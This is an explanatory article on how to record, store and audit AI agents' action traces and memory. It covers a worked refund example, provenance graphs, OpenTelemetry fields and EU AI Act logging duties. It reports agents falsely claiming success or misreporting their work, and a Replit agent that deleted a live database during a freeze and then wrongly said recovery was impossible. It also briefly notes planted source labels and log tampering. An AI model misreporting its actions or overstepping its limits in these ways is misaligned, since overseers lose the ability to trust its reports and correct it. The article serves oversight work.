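# Inspectable action histories and memory for AI agents

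## What an agent run leaves behind and why people inspect it

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by choosing actions one at a time, seeing the result of each before choosing the next. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and operate other programs. A run is one execution of a task, from the instruction to the final answer. Many agents also have a memory, which is information they store in one session and can use in later ones. An inspectable action history lets a person review a run to find out what the agent did, relied on and changed. Inspectable memory lets a person review the stored information in the same way.

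Aviation and accounting have long kept similar records, in flight recorders and audit trails. Agents have a further need for them because an agent picks its steps while it works, and the same instruction can produce different steps on different days. An ordinary program's steps are fixed in advance, so an engineer can read the code to learn what it will do. People also can't easily watch an agent throughout a long run. Anthropic, an AI company, reported in February 2026 that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by its programming agent, Claude Code, had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Someone who hands over work of that length usually comes back at the end and has to reconstruct what happened from whatever the run left behind.

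### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works through a task, and other agents follow much the same pattern. A run starts with an instruction from a user. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, combines that instruction with standing directions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model as input. The model responds with either a final message to the user, which ends the run, or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to do something such as run a command or look up an order. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the input and sends everything back to the model, which again responds with a final message or another call. A single instruction can set off hundreds of these calls.

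The closing message of an agent run is often its least important product. Bolin points out that a programming agent's main output is usually the code it has changed on someone's machine. The message (Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for") marks the point where control returns to the user.

Memory adds a second cycle. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes it as two equations, one for the action the agent takes at step t and one for what then happens to its memory:

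aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, xₜ is the incoming text, Mₜ is the current memory, R fetches the entries that seem relevant, gₜ is the current goals, and π is the model's choice. In the second equation, U updates the memory using the action, its result oₜ and any score rₜ. U may summarise, merge or delete entries as well as append them, so a person who opens the memory a month later may find something different from what the agent read. What the agent reads affects what it does, which affects what it writes to memory, and Du warns that one bad entry can affect many later steps.

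The step-by-step record of a run is its trace, which laboratories often call a transcript. Each part of the loop can leave something there, in memory or in the outside world:

| Part of the loop | In the trace | In memory | In the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The request | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| Model input | Directions, tool list, memory entries the harness loaded | Nothing new | Nothing |
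| Tool call | The tool and the details sent to it | A new or changed entry, if the tool writes to memory | Possibly a changed file, a payment, a sent email |
| Result | The data or error that came back | Nothing, unless the agent stores it | Nothing further |
| Next step | Reasoning text, if the harness keeps it | Nothing, unless the agent stores it | Nothing until the next call |
| Final answer | The closing message | Sometimes a summary of the session | A person who now believes the message |

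The trace can still be incomplete. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, part of which OpenAI encrypts. Anyone who wants the full history has to save it separately during the run.

### A refund in twelve steps

Suppose, as an invented example, that an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. In spring the shop allowed refunds of up to $100 without a supervisor's approval, and the agent stored that rule in its memory. In summer the shop lowered the limit to $50 and changed its policy page, but nobody touched the memory entry. In autumn a customer writes that an $80 kettle arrived cracked. The run goes like this:

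1. The agent receives the customer's message.
2. It looks up the customer's account.
3. It looks up the order: one kettle, $80, delivered four days earlier.
4. It opens the customer's photograph, which shows the crack.
5. It checks for earlier refunds on the order and finds none.
6. It searches its memory for refund rules and reads the entry "Refunds up to $100 need no approval."
7. It concludes, in its reasoning text, that $80 is within the limit.
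8. It calls the payment tool to refund $80.
9. It receives the payment tool's confirmation.
10. It marks the order as refunded.
11. It writes a new memory entry: "Cracked kettle, refunded $80, no approval needed."
12. It closes the case with the report "refunded under policy."

The agent never opens the policy page, and the refund is paid without the approval it needed. The customer is content and no error appears. Step 11 makes the problem slightly worse, because on its next run the agent will find two entries that agree with each other.

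Agents do make this sort of mistake. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which new evidence had made a stored belief outdated, and found that models often accept an outdated assumption when a user's question contains one. Du observes that recalling outdated information can be worse than recalling nothing. In the kettle example, an agent with an empty memory might have checked the policy page.

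### Three ways of finding out what happened

A supervisor who has a question about the kettle can read the agent's own account (its self-report), read the trace, or check the current state of the payment system and the policy page. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the trace from the outcome using a flight booking as an example. The agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

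An agent's self-report can contradict the trace. In one test case from *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs that go wrong without any attacker, an agent tries to email a meeting agenda, the mail tool returns a connection error, and the agent tells the user that the email has reached everyone. The trace shows the error and the false statement next to each other. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports.

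What an agent says it did can also contradict what actually happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer about a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. In the study's customer-service tests, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs, where a simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani suggests that independent checking may reduce such claims, though a single domain is not enough to establish the cause.

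A trace can be wrong about the world too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, a system that browses the web on a user's behalf. One participant believed a log entry that said the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the browser showed two. A trace can also accurately record false information that the agent received. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which an agent's request to return a purchase got a forged success response. The agent declared the job finished at step 5 without checking the order's status.

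Even an accurate trace can go out of date. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal treatment of when people may rely on AI systems, notes that reading something may lengthen the trace without changing the world, writing may change both, and an unobserved outside event may change the world without changing the trace. For example, if the customer's bank rejects the $80 the next morning, the trace still ends with a successful payment.

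Checking the current state can't replace reading the trace, because the current state carries no history. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that if a system hasn't recorded where its stored information came from, an auditor can inspect only the current value. For example, if someone corrects the shop's memory entry from $100 to $50 on Tuesday, a supervisor who looks on Wednesday finds the right rule and a refund that doesn't match it. Only the trace can still show the $100 version, and only if it kept the entry's text and not just a pointer to it.

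So the supervisor needs to read the trace alongside the policy page. The twelve steps look careful on their own, because the agent checked the order, the photograph and the refund history before applying a rule. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' evidence, distinguishes what influenced an action from what supported it, and points out that a false memory item can cause an action without supporting it. The distinction also applies when the outcome happens to be right. If the kettle had cost $40, the refund would have been within policy, but the agent would still have based it on a rule that no longer existed.

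### Trust, and what it should rest on

Inspecting the kettle run lets the shop correct the memory entry and helps it decide how far to rely on the agent tomorrow. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and other machinery, provides the standard vocabulary for that decision. It defines trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour, and calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities leads to misuse. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Too little trust leads to disuse, as among paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

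Trust calibration for agents is the match between how much a person relies on an agent and how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. Overreliance is accepting an agent's output when it is wrong, as when the supervisor reads "refunded under policy" and moves on. Needless rejection, the opposite error, is refusing or redoing work that was right, as the same supervisor might do a week later by reworking every $12 refund by hand.

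A supervisor needs to know which cases to doubt, not just how often the agent is right. If an agent handles 90 of every 100 cases correctly, and a supervisor who knows this accepts 90 of them at random, the supervisor will on average accept nine of the ten wrong cases and reject nine right ones. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for trust that attaches to a particular function or moment, and the shop needs both kinds. Its agent is dependable on refunds under $50 but not above, and it handled $80 refunds correctly in spring and wrongly in autumn, although nothing inside it had changed.

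Lee and See name three sound bases for trust in automation: performance (how well it has done), process (how it operates) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A trace supplies evidence about the first two. Polished prose isn't evidence of any of them, but appearances sway people anyway. Lee and See report that pilots became more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. AI judges are swayed in a similar way. When Advani asked language models to decide whether agents had finished their tasks, they scored runs containing confident completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what had happened.

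An agent's general reputation is a better guide than its fluency because it reflects somebody's experience, but that experience may come from other tasks and another setup. Anthropic's guide stresses that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. Memory should be included too, since two shops can run the same model with the same harness and still issue different refunds because of one old memory entry, which no published test score would reveal.

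A few successful runs are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. By the guide's calculation, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing three trials in a row. Watching the process can also mislead people. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by citing the "reasonable" process the agent had followed. Two decades earlier, Lee and See had warned that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust, and advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust".

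### A log and an audit view

A log is the stored collection of traces and system events from many runs. An audit view is a display built from a trace to help a person answer particular questions about the run. For the kettle, a useful question would be which rule allowed the $80 payment and whether that rule is still in force. The log contains part of the answer, split between steps 6 and 8, but the current policy is not in the trace. A good audit view would show the payment next to the memory entry it was based on, the date of that entry, today's $50 limit and the missing approval.

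*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, recommends organising audit records into causal decision paths, which would connect the payment to the entry that led to it. *HANSEL* (2026) demonstrates a working view for web agents that lets people check an answer against the evidence pages behind it. Listing the steps alone does not achieve this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the usual practice of describing and summarising an agent's actions creates "an illusion of accountability", because a list detailed enough to expose an error is too long to read and a summary can hide the error.

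Whoever is responsible for the shop's agent therefore has several tasks, which must be done in order. They must first record the run, including what the agent read from memory, then protect the record from later alteration and display it so that people can answer questions from it. People have to read the record even when no customer has complained. Once someone notices the $100 entry, the shop must search its other runs for refunds that relied on it and investigate how the entry stayed in memory after the rule ended. Last, the shop has to test whether access to all this helps supervisors tell the refunds they should accept from the ones they should stop.

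## Deciding what to record

It is safer to decide what to record by starting from the questions people will ask later and choosing the fields that answer them. Saving whatever the harness already prints is easier, but engineers usually design that output to find slow or failing calls. For the kettle refund, it might include the payment tool's name, a time and a success code, which would help someone repair a broken payment service but wouldn't reveal that the refund was unapproved.

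Peng and Li (2026) collected such questions in *What Did It Actually Do?* by interviewing 16 people about OpenClaw, an agent that can install software, edit files and run commands on a person's own computer. Participants often doubted that they could tell what the agent had changed. They wanted to know afterwards what it had touched, downloaded and opened, and why. One asked for "a summary of what is still there now". Another said that a list of five changes would be little use without the cause of each one. The sample was small, and the participants were aged 20 to 38 and mostly thinking about personal machines, so a company's auditor might add questions about cost or legal responsibility, but the basic questions still apply to the shop.

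### Five questions and their fields

Peng and Li turn these concerns into a trace model with five parts: actions, resources, authorities, triggers and persistence deltas (their term for persistent changes).

| Question | Part of the model | What to store | In the kettle run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action | Type, time or order, status, place in the task | A call to the payment tool for $80, which succeeded |
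| What did it touch? | Resource | Files, accounts, credentials, services, websites | The order, the photograph, the memory, the payment account |
| Under whose authority? | Authority | Tool, environment, account used, any prior approval | The shop's refund account, with no approval |
| What prompted it? | Trigger | The instruction, tool result, web page or memory entry that led to it | The complaint, and the entry with the $100 limit |
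| What remains? | Persistence delta | Anything still changed when the run ends | $80 paid, the order marked as refunded, a new memory entry |

Ordinary logs cover authority and triggers least well. Peng and Li found that participants often confused what an agent was capable of with what it had permission to do in a given session, and people reading a log can make the same mistake. The shop's payment tool will pay $80 to anyone the agent names, but since the summer the agent has had permission to spend only $50 on its own. A success code from the tool shows that the payment was possible, but not whether anyone allowed it.

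The last row of the table requires data from outside the agent's own log. For example, a command to install one program may also install a dozen others and edit a settings file, but the log will contain only the command. Peng and Li therefore assume that three kinds of data are available: the agent's actions, changes to files and other resources, and context such as approvals. To detect the changes, the harness has to compare the state of the machine before and after an action. So far they have used their event format only in a mock-up, which they tried in a small user study. Collecting the changes reliably on a real machine is likely to be harder than displaying them.

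### What caused the refund and what justified it

A trigger field can show that a memory entry led to a payment, but not that the entry justified it. To record both, Wang and colleagues use a provenance graph, a diagram of a run in which nodes stand for things and events and labelled arrows stand for the relations between them. They write it as

G = (V, E, τ, λ, α)

where V is the set of nodes, E is the set of arrows, τ gives each node a type, λ gives each arrow a label, and α attaches details such as times and content. Apart from the people and programs that act, every node is either an artifact, which has content that a reader can compare with other content, or an occurrence, which someone or something carried out over a period of time. A memory entry is an artifact and a payment call is an occurrence. One line of an ordinary log often mixes the call, its arguments and its result, so building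 the graph means splitting that line up.

The arrows carry nine labels:

| Relation | Meaning | In the kettle run | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness gave an artifact to a step | Step 7 received the $100 entry | Read the log |
| Generate | A step produced an artifact | The payment call produced a confirmation | Read the log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | "Refunded" replaced the order's earlier status | Read the log, if the store keeps versions |
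| Derive | One text came from transforming another | "No approval needed" in the new entry came from the old one | Compare the texts |
| Trigger | Something made a step happen at all | The $100 entry led to a payment without approval | Rerun without the entry |
| Depend on | Something shaped how a step ran | The order record set the amount at $80 | Rerun with a different price |
| Support | Content, taken as true, warrants a claim | The photograph warrants "the kettle is cracked" | Judge the contents |
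| Contradict | Two contents cannot both hold | The $50 policy page and the $100 entry | Judge the contents |
| Invalidate | A later and sufficiently authoritative source ends an item's use as a reason | The summer policy change ended the $100 entry | Judge the contents, sources and dates |

To find out whether the old entry caused the refund, the shop would rerun the case from step 6 without the entry. If the agent then opened the policy page and asked a supervisor for approval, the entry had triggered the unapproved payment. Whether the entry was true wouldn't affect the result, because the agent wouldn't see it in the rerun.

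Whether the entry justified the refund depends on its content and its date. Under Wang and colleagues' definition of support, the reader takes the content as given. "Refunds up to $100 need no approval" would, if true, warrant paying $80 without approval, so a reviewer who compared only the entry with the agent's conclusion might find nothing wrong with step 7. But the entry caused the refund without justifying it, because the policy page had already invalidated the entry. The page was at least as authoritative as the entry's original source, and it changed after the agent stored the entry. From that day, the entry could no longer serve as a reason. The finished graph has a trigger arrow from the entry to the payment and an invalidate arrow from the new policy to the entry, dated months before the payment.

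The shop can't draw the second arrow from the trace alone, because it also needs the policy page and the date that page last changed. The entry needs a date too. A limit of $100 in April doesn't conflict with a limit of $50 in October. The shop's entry causes trouble partly because, without a date, it reads as a rule that still holds.

Wang and colleagues also label each arrow by its source. The harness records some arrows during the run, a person or another model infers others later, and the agent declares some itself. Declared arrows are the weakest. "Refunded under policy" is one, since it is the agent's statement that a policy supported the payment. Reasoning text belongs in the same class, because a model can act on a memory entry it never mentions or cite a document it didn't use.

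Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that a team with spare money log each step rather than each word, and spend the money on the ability to rerun cases and on consistent rules for human judgement, because no amount of detail in a log establishes either cause or support. The argument is sound, but reruns have limits. The shop can't refund the kettle again to see what happens, so it needs a simulated payment tool. A single rerun also proves little, because a model may choose differently on a second attempt even with the same input.

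In the kettle example, the graph also lacks the most obvious arrow, from a payment to the rule or person that permitted it. Wang and colleagues suggest authorisation as a possible tenth relation but don't settle whether to add it. Peng and Li's authority record fills that gap, so a shop would benefit from using both schemes.

### Two vocabularies to borrow

A team that invents all its own field names will struggle to move its records between tools. Two public vocabularies define many of the fields it needs.

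The older is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body, published in 2013. It describes how things came to be in terms of entities (a document, a payment confirmation), activities (a payment call) and agents (in PROV, any person or thing that bears responsibility). Standard relations connect them. In the kettle run, the payment call *used* the order record, and the confirmation *wasGeneratedBy* the call.

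Wang and colleagues build on PROV, keeping three of its relations unchanged (use, generate and derive) and making four others stricter. In PROV, for example, invalidating an entity ends its existence, but the shop's $100 entry remained in memory, readable and wrong, after the policy had invalidated it. PROV has no counterpart to the support and contradict relations, since it tracks how people and programs produced things and doesn't compare their contents. PROV can therefore record the history of the refund, but the shop needs an extension to record that the refund was unjustified.

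The newer vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises monitoring data for software. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Spans can be nested, so the span for a whole agent run can contain one for each model call and tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent and its version, the conversation, the requested model and the amount of text going in and out. For tool calls, the project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for the tool's name, type and description, and for the call's identifier, arguments, result and any error.

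The conventions make the arguments and the result optional, and by default they also leave out instructions, user messages and model output. A shop that installs standard monitoring and keeps the defaults may learn that the payment tool ran at 10:32 but not that the amount was $80. The tool-call fields also don't cover approvals or persistent changes, so the shop has to add its own fields for those.

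The field names are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. As of August 21, they still had the status "Development" and no official release. An earlier revision had changed how conversations appear in the data. According to the database company Greptime (2026), recording one event per message had filled long conversations with small records that were hard to search. The same revision renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for one name misses records that use the other. Anyone who adopts the conventions should store their version number with each record.

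The conventions now include memory operations, though the available software may not distinguish between them. A contributor, nagkumar91, proposed a package that records the operations of Mem0, a memory store for agents. The package uses the label `update_memory` both for adding an entry and for changing one. A reader who sees only that label for step 11 can't tell whether the agent wrote a new entry or overwrote the old rule.

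### One event in full

The invented record below covers step 8, the payment, and includes the confirmation from step 9. Field names beginning with `gen_ai` come from OpenTelemetry, and those beginning with `shop` are additions. OpenTelemetry would keep some of these fields, such as the agent's version, on the larger span around the call, but copying them here lets someone read the event on its own.

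```json
{
  "shop.event_id": "run-4471/step-08",
  "shop.started": "2026-10-14T10:32:07Z",
  "shop.ended": "2026-10-14T10:32:09Z",

  "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
  "gen_ai.agent.name": "refund-agent",
  "gen_ai.agent.version": "3.2.0",
  "gen_ai.conversation.id": "case-20981",
  "gen_ai.request.model": "example-model-2026-08",
  "gen_ai.request.temperature": 0.0,
  "shop.config": {
    "harness": "5.1.4",
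    "directions": "refund-directions-v12",
    "tool_list": "tools-v9"
  },

  "gen_ai.tool.name": "issue_refund",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_08",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {
    "order": "K-5530", "amount_usd": 80
  },
  "shop.resources": ["order K-5530", "refund account"],

  "shop.prompted_by": {
    "request": "step-01", "decision": "step-07"
  },
  "shop.memory_read": [{
    "id": "mem-017",
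    "version": 1,
    "written": "2026-04-03",
    "read_at": "step-06",
    "text": "Refunds up to $100 need no approval."
  }],

  "shop.authority": {
    "account": "refund-service",
    "environment": "production",
    "agent_claim": "within limit, no approval needed",
    "policy_in_force": "refund-policy-v7, limit $50",
    "approval_required": true,
    "approval_status": "none requested"
  },

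  "gen_ai.tool.call.result": {
    "status": "paid", "payment_id": "P-88213"
  },
  "shop.persistent_changes": ["$80 paid to customer"]
}
```

The authority block is the easiest part to get wrong. If the harness copied the agent's conclusion into the approval field, the record would contain "approval not required", and every later search for missing approvals would miss this refund. The agent's claim and the actual rule therefore need separate fields, and the harness has to fetch the rule from the policy system when the payment happens. A harness that can fetch the rule can also refuse a payment that breaks it, and probably should when the rule is a simple dollar limit. Separate fields are still useful for rules that need judgement, such as whether a photograph shows enough damage. When someone approves a payment, the event should include their name, the time and the request as they saw it.

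The event lists the memory entry as something the agent read, not as the cause of the action, because the harness can verify only that it gave the model the entry. The event also includes the entry's full text, in case someone edits the memory later.

The harness should write this event in two parts, saving everything down to the authority block before it makes the call and adding the result afterwards. If it writes nothing until the payment tool returns a result, a crash during the two-second call leaves a payment with no record.

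### Storing the model's input

The event records what the agent did at one step. The shop also needs the model's input to rerun the case or to see everything the model received. That input grows throughout a run because the harness resends the whole history at every step.

Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process (an English word is usually one or two). The input is 2,000 tokens long at step 1, 4,000 at step 2 and 200,000 at step 100. Saving the whole input every time stores

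2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10,100,000 tokens

while saving only what each step added stores 2,000 × 100 = 200,000. For a run of n steps the first method takes (n + 1)/2 times as much space, which is 50.5 times for 100 steps. The problem is easy to miss in testing. The kettle run, at the same rate, would need 156,000 tokens against 24,000, and few people would worry about that. A run of 200 steps would need 40.2 million against 400,000. At about four bytes a token, a thousand 100-step runs a day come to roughly 40 gigabytes with the first method and 0.8 with the second.

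Additions are enough to rebuild an input only when the harness does nothing except add. Many harnesses also shorten the history, as Codex does. To rebuild the exact input at any step, the shop has to save:

- the standing directions and the tool list, in the version and order that the model received;
- every addition exactly as sent, including the text of any memory entries;
- each point where the harness removed, shortened or reordered earlier text, with whatever it put in its place;
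- fixed copies of images and files, since a link may later lead to something else;
- any encrypted block that the provider returned and the harness sent back, even though the shop can't read it;
- the version of the harness, which determines how the pieces fit together.

The harness can also store a hash of the full input at each step. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing a single character produces a different code. If the rebuilt input gives the same hash, the reconstruction is exact. (The same device, used in a chain, helps protect a record from later alteration.)

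Standard monitoring tools can drop or change the records needed to reconstruct a run without anyone noticing. Many keep only a sample of traces to save money, which is fine for measuring speed but useless if the run being investigated isn't in the sample. The OpenTelemetry conventions also let software truncate long messages and alter content before storing it. They advise software that uploads content to separate storage to do so whether or not the trace is sampled, and an audit log needs that behaviour.

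Even a perfect copy of the input may not reproduce the agent's choice. Some providers accept a seed, a number that fixes the random part of a model's output, but according to OpenTelemetry's description, using the same seed only makes the same result "more likely". A provider may also change the model behind a name, so the shop should record both the model name it requested and the one returned with each response.

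### Privacy, access and deletion

A trace that can explain the kettle refund also contains the customer's name, address and complaint, and a photograph that may show their kitchen. OpenTelemetry leaves such content out by default because it is sensitive and bulky, and because the people who run a service may have no good reason to read customers' messages. For production systems where privacy or volume is a concern, its conventions recommend storing the content elsewhere and keeping only a reference in the trace.

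The shop could follow that advice by keeping two databases. The first would hold times, tool names, versions, amounts and approvals, and supervisors and engineers could search it freely. The second would hold messages, photographs and model inputs. A supervisor would open it for a particular case, and the system would record who opened it and why. When the system deletes content at the end of its storage period, it should record the date and reason in the first database, so that a later reader doesn't mistake routine deletion for a cover-up.

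Redaction, the removal of sensitive details, works best before the text reaches the model. If the harness withholds the card number and gives the model a label such as "card-A", the number never enters the trace, and a reader can still check that the refund went to the card used to buy the kettle. Removing the number afterwards also protects the customer, but the saved input no longer matches what the model received. Replacing a phone number with its hash doesn't protect it, because anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. Automatic filters can also remove too much. For example, deleting every dollar amount from the kettle trace would delete the evidence of the mistake.

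Deletion periods need to allow for errors that are discovered long after their cause. The agent stored its $100 rule in April and misused it in October. If the shop deletes traces after 90 days, nobody investigating in October can see the session in which the agent wrote the rule. A sensible exception is to keep the trace of the session that produced a memory entry, along with the entry's history, for as long as the entry is in use.

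The shop should save its own copy of all this during the run rather than rely on its model provider. A provider may keep copies of requests, but it deletes them on a schedule set for its own purposes. Some harnesses save space by sending the provider a reference to an earlier conversation it has stored, instead of the conversation itself. Once the provider deletes that conversation, the reference in the shop's record points to nothing. The contract should specify how long the provider keeps requests and who at the provider can read them.

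Providers may also withhold reasoning text. Some return a summary, or an encrypted block that the customer can't read. The supervisor might then find nothing under step 7 except a count of reasoning tokens, which Greptime lists among the additions to OpenTelemetry in version 1.41. The supervisor can still follow the kettle case fairly well, because the trace includes the memory entry at step 6 and the payment at step 8. The record should state whether the reasoning text is complete, summarised, encrypted or missing, since a reader could easily mistake a summary for the original.

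### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act will require AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system after its release, and let the deployer (the organisation using it) monitor its operation.

Under Article 19, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26. However, the guide wrongly presents a list of required log items, including the start and end of each use and the people who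 verified the results, as applying to every high-risk system. Article 12 requires those items only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance by features such as their faces.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules for the areas listed in the Act's Annex III were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the official journal on July 24 and, as the National Law Review reports, entered into force three days later, less than a week before the deadline. The EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended, now gives these dates for the part of the Act that contains all three articles:

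| Type of high-risk system | Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems used in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery | August 2, 2028 |

An agent that gives refunds for cracked kettles probably falls outside both groups. If the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent could come under credit assessment, and the shop would need legal advice.

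Even for high-risk systems, the EU AI Act leaves most of the choices in this section open. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. For instance, Article 12 doesn't mention memory entries, so whether a log must include them depends on the system's purpose and risks.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and according to the amending regulation, their late arrival is one reason for the extra burden on companies. The relevant standard is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. It was still a draft in 2025, so a company designing its logs around it should check its current status with ISO and work from the latest text.

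## Making sure the record can be believed

In the sample event for the kettle refund, the agent supplied the conclusion that no approval was needed, the harness supplied the time and the details of the call, and the payment system supplied the payment number. Before relying on any of these, a supervisor needs to know where it came from and who could have changed it since. An auditor or an unhappy customer has even more reason to ask, because the shop keeps the file and might want to change it.

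### Ranking records by their writer

The table starts with the record that the agent can most easily distort and ends with the one that neither the agent nor the shop controls.

| Writer | In the kettle run | What it can get wrong | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | "Refunded under policy" | The facts, and its own reasons | Anything it doesn't mention |
| The harness | The call for $80 and the reply | It copies a false reply word for word, and a bug can mislabel a step | Actions that bypass it, and steps its developers didn't log |
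| The system acted on | The payment system's entry for P-88213 | A payment that later fails may still look complete | What the agent had read, and why it paid |
| An independent party | The bank's statement showing $80 | Dates may lag by a day or two | Nearly everything else about the run |

The more reliable records here are less detailed. The bank can confirm that $80 left the account, but only the trace can show that the agent had read an old memory entry. A supervisor therefore reads the upper rows for a description of what happened and checks it against the lower ones.

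The harness ranks above the agent because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the harness should write each record itself, to a store that the agent can't modify. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. If the shop's agent can run commands on the machine that holds its log, the log belongs in the table's first row, no matter which program wrote it.

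A harness also records only what its developers thought to log. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for an agent recorder, instead records what crossed the network and where it went. Shah and Kathrotia measured a related gap with 240 simulated runs, half of them containing a planted fault. In some of the faulty runs, the harness dropped a user's instruction while shortening the conversation, and in others it reused an old approval after undoing a step. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7% of the faults, while records of every movement of information between the conversation, the memory and the outside world exposed 98.3%. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so similar records would probably expose a smaller share of faults elsewhere. The low figure for tool calls alone is still plausible, because several of the faults happened between calls.

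The harness also has to label sources itself. A web page can contain the line "Source: official refund policy", and a poorly designed harness might store that as the origin of the text. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which one planted line like this defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to tie each result to the call that produced it and ignore any source named in its text.

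*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains the value of an independent party by comparing a flight recorder with a logbook. The crew writes the logbook, so readers have to take the crew's word even if it is honest. Most agent logs have the same weakness. A manufacturer seals the flight recorder and an outside investigator opens it, so nobody has to rely on the crew's account.

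### Checking the trace against the outside state

For each persistent change in the kettle trace, a supervisor checks the system that should have changed. The supervisor should do this through a separate, read-only account, not through the agent. For the refund, the payment system should have an entry numbered P-88213 for $80, with the right order and a status of "paid". The check is easier if the harness sends its own event number with the payment request, so that both records include it. The check is also worth repeating a few days later, in case the bank has returned the money.

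This finds unsupported claims in the trace, like the shopping-cart entry that listed one item too many. It can't find actions that are missing from the trace. To find those, the supervisor has to list every payment made from the refund account and look for the matching event. If the payment system shows 212 refunds for October and the log contains 211, somebody has to find out why. The extra refund may have come from an action that bypassed the harness or from a person using the agent's account, or a crash may have kept it from being logged.

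Accountants call this reconciliation. It works well for payments because the payment system keeps its own records, but less well for actions that only read data. If the agent opens a customer's file and copies an address, the customer database doesn't change, so the shop can reconcile that step only if the database keeps its own access log.

### What an agent's own report is worth

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out a programming agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent such changes. In a post reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him that every version of the database was gone and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. He wrote that the rollback worked,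 and he recovered the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the agent's statement that it had deleted production data. Trying the rollback showed that its statement about recovery was false. Reading about the feature might not have settled this, because a description quoted by The Stack says that a rollback covers "any database changes" but also refers to the development environment. The agent also said it had panicked when its queries came back empty, which no outside record could confirm or refute. A model that writes "I panicked" may be producing what a person would say after deleting a database.

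Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account. The false statement mattered because someone who believed it could have given up on data that was still there.

A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a way of training AI models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

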